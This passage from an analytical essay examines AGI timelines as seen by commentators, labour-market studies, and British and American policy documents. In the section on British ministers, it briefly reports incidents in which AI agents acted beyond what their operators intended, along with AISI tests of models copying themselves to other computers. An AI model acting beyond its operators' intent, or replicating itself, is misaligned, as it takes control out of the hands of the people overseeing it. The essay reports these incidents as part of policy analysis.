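Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He says its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. If he is right, some of the failures Marcus listed no longer apply, but this is the judgement of one enthusiastic user with early access. Mollick's definition is close to Buchanan's "something like it", though he points out that it leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

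Payroll data show little sign that AI is replacing people on a large scale. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy in ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 19% figure is not a count of young workers who lost their jobs to AI.

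冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the gap had been about 15% in July 2025 and came mainly from firms hiring fewer people. 冷眸 also notes that the study's comparison is descriptive and does not establish that AI was the cause. Part of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap shrinks once the researchers account for education.

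Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the same trouble in a national survey. Unemployment among recent American graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' exposed occupations, but Fairlie and Wu count her as employed.

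Neither study can show whether Buchanan's forecast is right, because he was talking about what AI would be able to do, and firms can take years to reorganise around a new tool. He told ChinaTalk that the use of AI in products was still at a very early stage. By January 2029, AI might be able to do many demanding jobs while most people in those jobs still have them. Tests like Epoch's, repeated in law firms, hospitals and insurance offices, would be a better check on his forecast than the unemployment rate.

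## What British and American policy documents assume

Unlike Buchanan's forecast, policy documents commit governments to rules and spending. Three questions help to identify the timeline behind each document: whether it names AGI, whether it gives a timeframe, and whether its measures would still make sense if AGI were twenty years away. If the measures wouldn't make sense, the officials are relying on something like AGI arriving sooner. Measures that make sense on any timeline are weaker evidence of what officials expect. For example, a minister might fund better cyber defences whether they expect AGI in 2028 or never.

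### The AI Security Institute

Britain's most direct official statement about AGI is one sentence in the introduction to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI had found AI matching or passing human experts in a growing number of fields, and considered it "plausible that in the coming years" this trend might lead to capabilities widely acknowledged as AGI, or to "otherwise transformative AI".

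AISI hedged this heavily. It gave no end date for "the coming years", and it tied AGI to what people widely acknowledge instead of defining it. A few paragraphs later, it warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

The evidence came from two years of tests on more than 30 models. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. On apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, success rose from under 9% to about 50%. Biologists with PhDs averaged 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or roughly 61%. AISI also found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

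These are large gains, but AISI chose the fields because they matter for security, and perfect scores in all of them would leave most cognitive work untested. The models also did worse on tasks with many steps. They could look up the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order. On tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, success rose from under 5% to over 60%, but AISI had simplified the tasks and the models were weakest at the later stages. AISI acknowledged that going from these results to AGI is an extrapolation.

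Progress has since been faster than AISI estimated. In the 2025 report, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May. At that rate, task length would multiply by 5.9 in a year, rather than by 2.8. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, so AISI could no longer measure its limit with this test. AISI cautioned that these results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

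AISI came closest to giving a date in autumn 2025, when *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* examined what stood between existing systems and AI that could automate most cognitive labour. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time, the paper projected that models would be able to complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2030. METR's 2026 results would bring that forward to 2027 or 2028. But the researchers mostly interviewed experts who think scaling up language models will be enough to reach AGI, and they acknowledged that this did not represent the full range of opinion. Even these experts saw barriers, including work that is hard to check, messy surroundings and learning on the job. When Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a vending machine, the business failed to make a profit.

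Other AISI work prepares for new capabilities without predicting when they will arrive. AISI's May 2025 research agenda covers the risks that researchers must address as capabilities advance. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, described exercises and briefings that helped national security officials plan for "plausible futures" and coordinate faster in a crisis. A crisis exercise needs a believable scenario, but it is equally useful whether the crisis comes in two years or ten.

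### What British ministers said

The UK government published two documents of its own alongside AISI's report, and neither mentions AGI. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) refers only to preparing for "the possibility of rapid transformative impacts". Officials stressed in the press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the findings were not a prediction. Someone who read only these documents would learn that AI was improving quickly, but not that a government body thought AGI plausible within years. The omission may have been deliberate, or the press office may have preferred test results to speculation.

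Ministers did discuss AGI when members of Parliament asked about it. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), described "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and superintelligence but said the government must take the possibility seriously. Narayan (2026) repeated the line about AGI in a January answer with the same title. This position is reasonable, but it is compatible with any date for AGI.

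Later that month, members of the House of Lords called for an international moratorium on developing superintelligence, and a minister rejected the idea. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* that the minister argued Britain would best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI. We can infer little about the government's timeline from this position, because a government could hold it if it thought superintelligence was remote, or if it thought superintelligence was close and nobody could stop it.

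By the autumn of 2026 ministers sounded much more urgent. In September Narayan told Parliament about AISI's shorter doubling time and about incidents over the summer in which AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control. He called this a "dangerous tipping point" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a news release from his office. AISI's directors had written to him about the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

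Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The Budget had just added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The cyber defences would be worth buying even if AGI were far off, particularly after a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham suspected AI tools had enabled. He did not name AGI or give a year, but he also sought an "urgent" international agreement on keeping control of self-improving AI, which is harder to explain if he thought such AI was twenty years away.

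### The 2030 scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, has given the fullest British treatment of timing. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which GO-Science staff wrote in 2023. Each report describes five futures. The new ones follow three paths, on which AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely they are. The slowest path is faster than the OECD's slowest, because progress slows only after 2028 and AI in 2030 is still substantially more capable than in 2026.

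According to GO-Science, AGI could come before 2030 if developers can extend current techniques quickly enough, or significantly later if it needs a fundamentally new approach. GO-Science advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the threshold, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before reaching it. An earlier UK government paper similarly argued that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, not from whether it matches humans at a wide enough range of tasks.

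The number of GO-Science's five scenarios that include AGI by 2030 depends on how AGI is defined. GO-Science's glossary defines it as human-level performance or better across "most" cognitive tasks, and three scenarios meet that definition. Two follow the middle path, in which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, and in the third AI outperforms experts at virtually everything. An annex also cites a stricter definition, under which AGI can do *any* cognitive task that a human can, and at most one scenario meets it. GO-Science chose the scenarios to differ from one another and to be useful for testing policies, so neither count is a probability.

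According to the title page, the scenarios are not government policy, but they can still become planning assumptions once departments use them. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, adapted them to test its own strategies. It treated highly capable AI as a baseline, keeping only the three scenarios in which AI at least matches most people at most cognitive tasks. This was sensible for a stress test, which should include hard cases. But if the department later plans its staffing on the same basis, it will have adopted a fairly short AGI timeline without anyone having argued for it.

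### The Biden administration and Congress

Biden administration officials avoided the term "AGI". In the National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024, they wrote about "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose systems near the leading edge. The memorandum told the American AI Safety Institute to seek, within 180 days, voluntary tests of at least two such models before release. It also told agencies to help protect AI developers from foreign spies and to make it easier for skilled researchers to immigrate, and none of these instructions depends on AGI being close.

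The Commerce Department introduced controls on exporting advanced chips to China in October 2022, citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons and surveillance. That concern was current and had nothing to do with AGI, so the controls could make sense as arms control on any timeline. But Buchanan defended them as a way to gain time before very capable AI arrived, and they can be a good strategy for that purpose only if AGI is near. If the controls hold Chinese developers back by three years and AGI is four years away, the delay could decide who builds it first. If AGI is twenty years away, China has plenty of time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a strong reason to do so.

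The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was much blunter. In its November 2024 annual report, it recommended above all that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before China. The commissioners gave no date, but the comparison suggests a short timeline. The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb three years after its launch in 1942, and it made sense because physicists already had good reason to think a bomb was possible. If AGI were twenty years away, a crash programme would be an expensive way to do basic research. The recommendation was not binding, and Congress did not create the programme.

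Congress passed a far more modest measure. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI by April 2026. The committee must, among other things, study the technologies that could lead to AGI and report back in early 2027. American law thus names AGI, but only as something for officials to study, so little effort would be wasted if AGI turned out to be twenty years away.

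### The Trump administration's scepticism

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the first day of his second term. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, his officials commonly thought at the time that people were greatly exaggerating what AI could do. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

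America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 concentrated on building data centres, exporting American technology and removing regulations, with some testing of frontier models for security risks. It did not mention AGI, but the administration did assume that AI would complement Americans' work and not replace it. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Buchanan's expectation of AI that could replace people in demanding jobs, although they could both be right, since employers may keep people whom AI could replace. The administration also hedged a little by calling for research on job losses and for retraining.

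David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, explained why he doubted a rapid take-off in a post on X in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. People who feared a take-off had expected one company's model to start improving itself and leave the others far behind. Sacks wrote that the leading models instead had similar scores and were developing different strengths, and that companies kept overtaking one another. He added that the models needed people to supply context, write the prompts and check the answers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

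If Sacks was right, rules designed for AGI would impose costs for no benefit, and the leading companies would be best able to afford them. This is the argument behind his remark, quoted by Platformer, about a "doomer industrial complex" pursuing regulatory capture.

The close competition he cited does suggest that no company had a runaway lead in 2025. But it is much weaker evidence of whether AGI is near, because several companies could reach AGI within months of one another. The need for human help is better evidence, and Epoch's tests of real work show that AI still needed it in late 2026. His confidence about self-improvement looks premature, because METR found that AI had probably sped up Anthropic's own research. Krishnan's claim was the weaker of the two, because one disappointing release cannot disprove a forecast that still has years to run.

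### The turn in 2026

The administration changed course because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described the government as quietly reviving the pre-release reviews it had once mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The Information reports that fears of a cybersecurity catastrophe, among bankers as well as intelligence agencies, helped upend Trump's hands-off agenda.

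In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which the government could see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The policy doesn't depend on a short AGI timeline, because a model that can hack a bank is an immediate problem even if AGI never arrives. Some of his officials may have shortened their timelines, but the order alone doesn't show that they had.

The administration's new vocabulary is even easier to misread. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, and ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their name for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the federal term also covers simple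 AI such as spam filters. Its use in an American document therefore does not imply that AGI has arrived or is close.

The British government may also have picked up the phrase. Two weeks later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". If he meant the term in its older sense, this would be the boldest statement on timing by any British minister. But he did not define it, and may equally have been borrowing a slogan.

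### Stating a timeline and acting on one

| Document | Names AGI? | Gives a time? | Sensible if AGI is twenty years away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Yes | "In the coming years" | Yes |
| GO-Science's 2026 scenarios | Yes | Before 2030 or significantly later | Yes |
| Burnham's November announcement | No | No | The cyber defences are; the urgency of the agreement is not |
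| National Security Memorandum | No | No | Yes |
| Chip export controls | No | No | As arms control, but hardly as an AGI strategy |
| Commission's AGI recommendation | Yes | No | No |
| AI Action Plan | No | No | Yes |
| Defence authorisation act | Yes | No | Yes |

The documents that discuss AGI timing most openly commit governments to the least. AISI can call AGI plausible "in the coming years", and GO-Science can allow for it before 2030, because no budget depends on either statement. Governments give no timeline for the measures that rely most on a short one, such as chip controls used to gain time.

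Officials have good reasons to leave dates out. They would first have to agree on what AGI is, and GO-Science has not settled on one definition even within a single document. Estimates also go out of date quickly. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7 in about three months, so a law based on the first figure would have been obsolete before Parliament passed it. A missed date could also discredit sound measures. If a minister justified model testing by predicting AGI in 2028 and it didn't arrive, opponents would call for an end to testing in 2029, although the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks would remain. Safety rules can avoid this by applying when a model gains a dangerous ability.

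But some decisions cannot wait for a trigger. A student who starts medical school in 2027 will become a consultant radiologist in about 2040. The health department has to decide soon how many radiologists to train, and it cannot pick a number without assuming something about what AI will be able to do by then. If that assumption is left unstated, it is harder to challenge, and the health department could plan for AI that matches most people by 2030 while the education department plans for something like today's chatbots, without either noticing the conflict.

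The case for stating a timeline seems stronger for spending of this kind. A department could publish the range of dates it considered, roughly how likely it thought each part of the range was, and what it would do differently at either end. GO-Science excluded likelihoods from its scenarios, so departments that use the scenarios will have to estimate likelihoods themselves.
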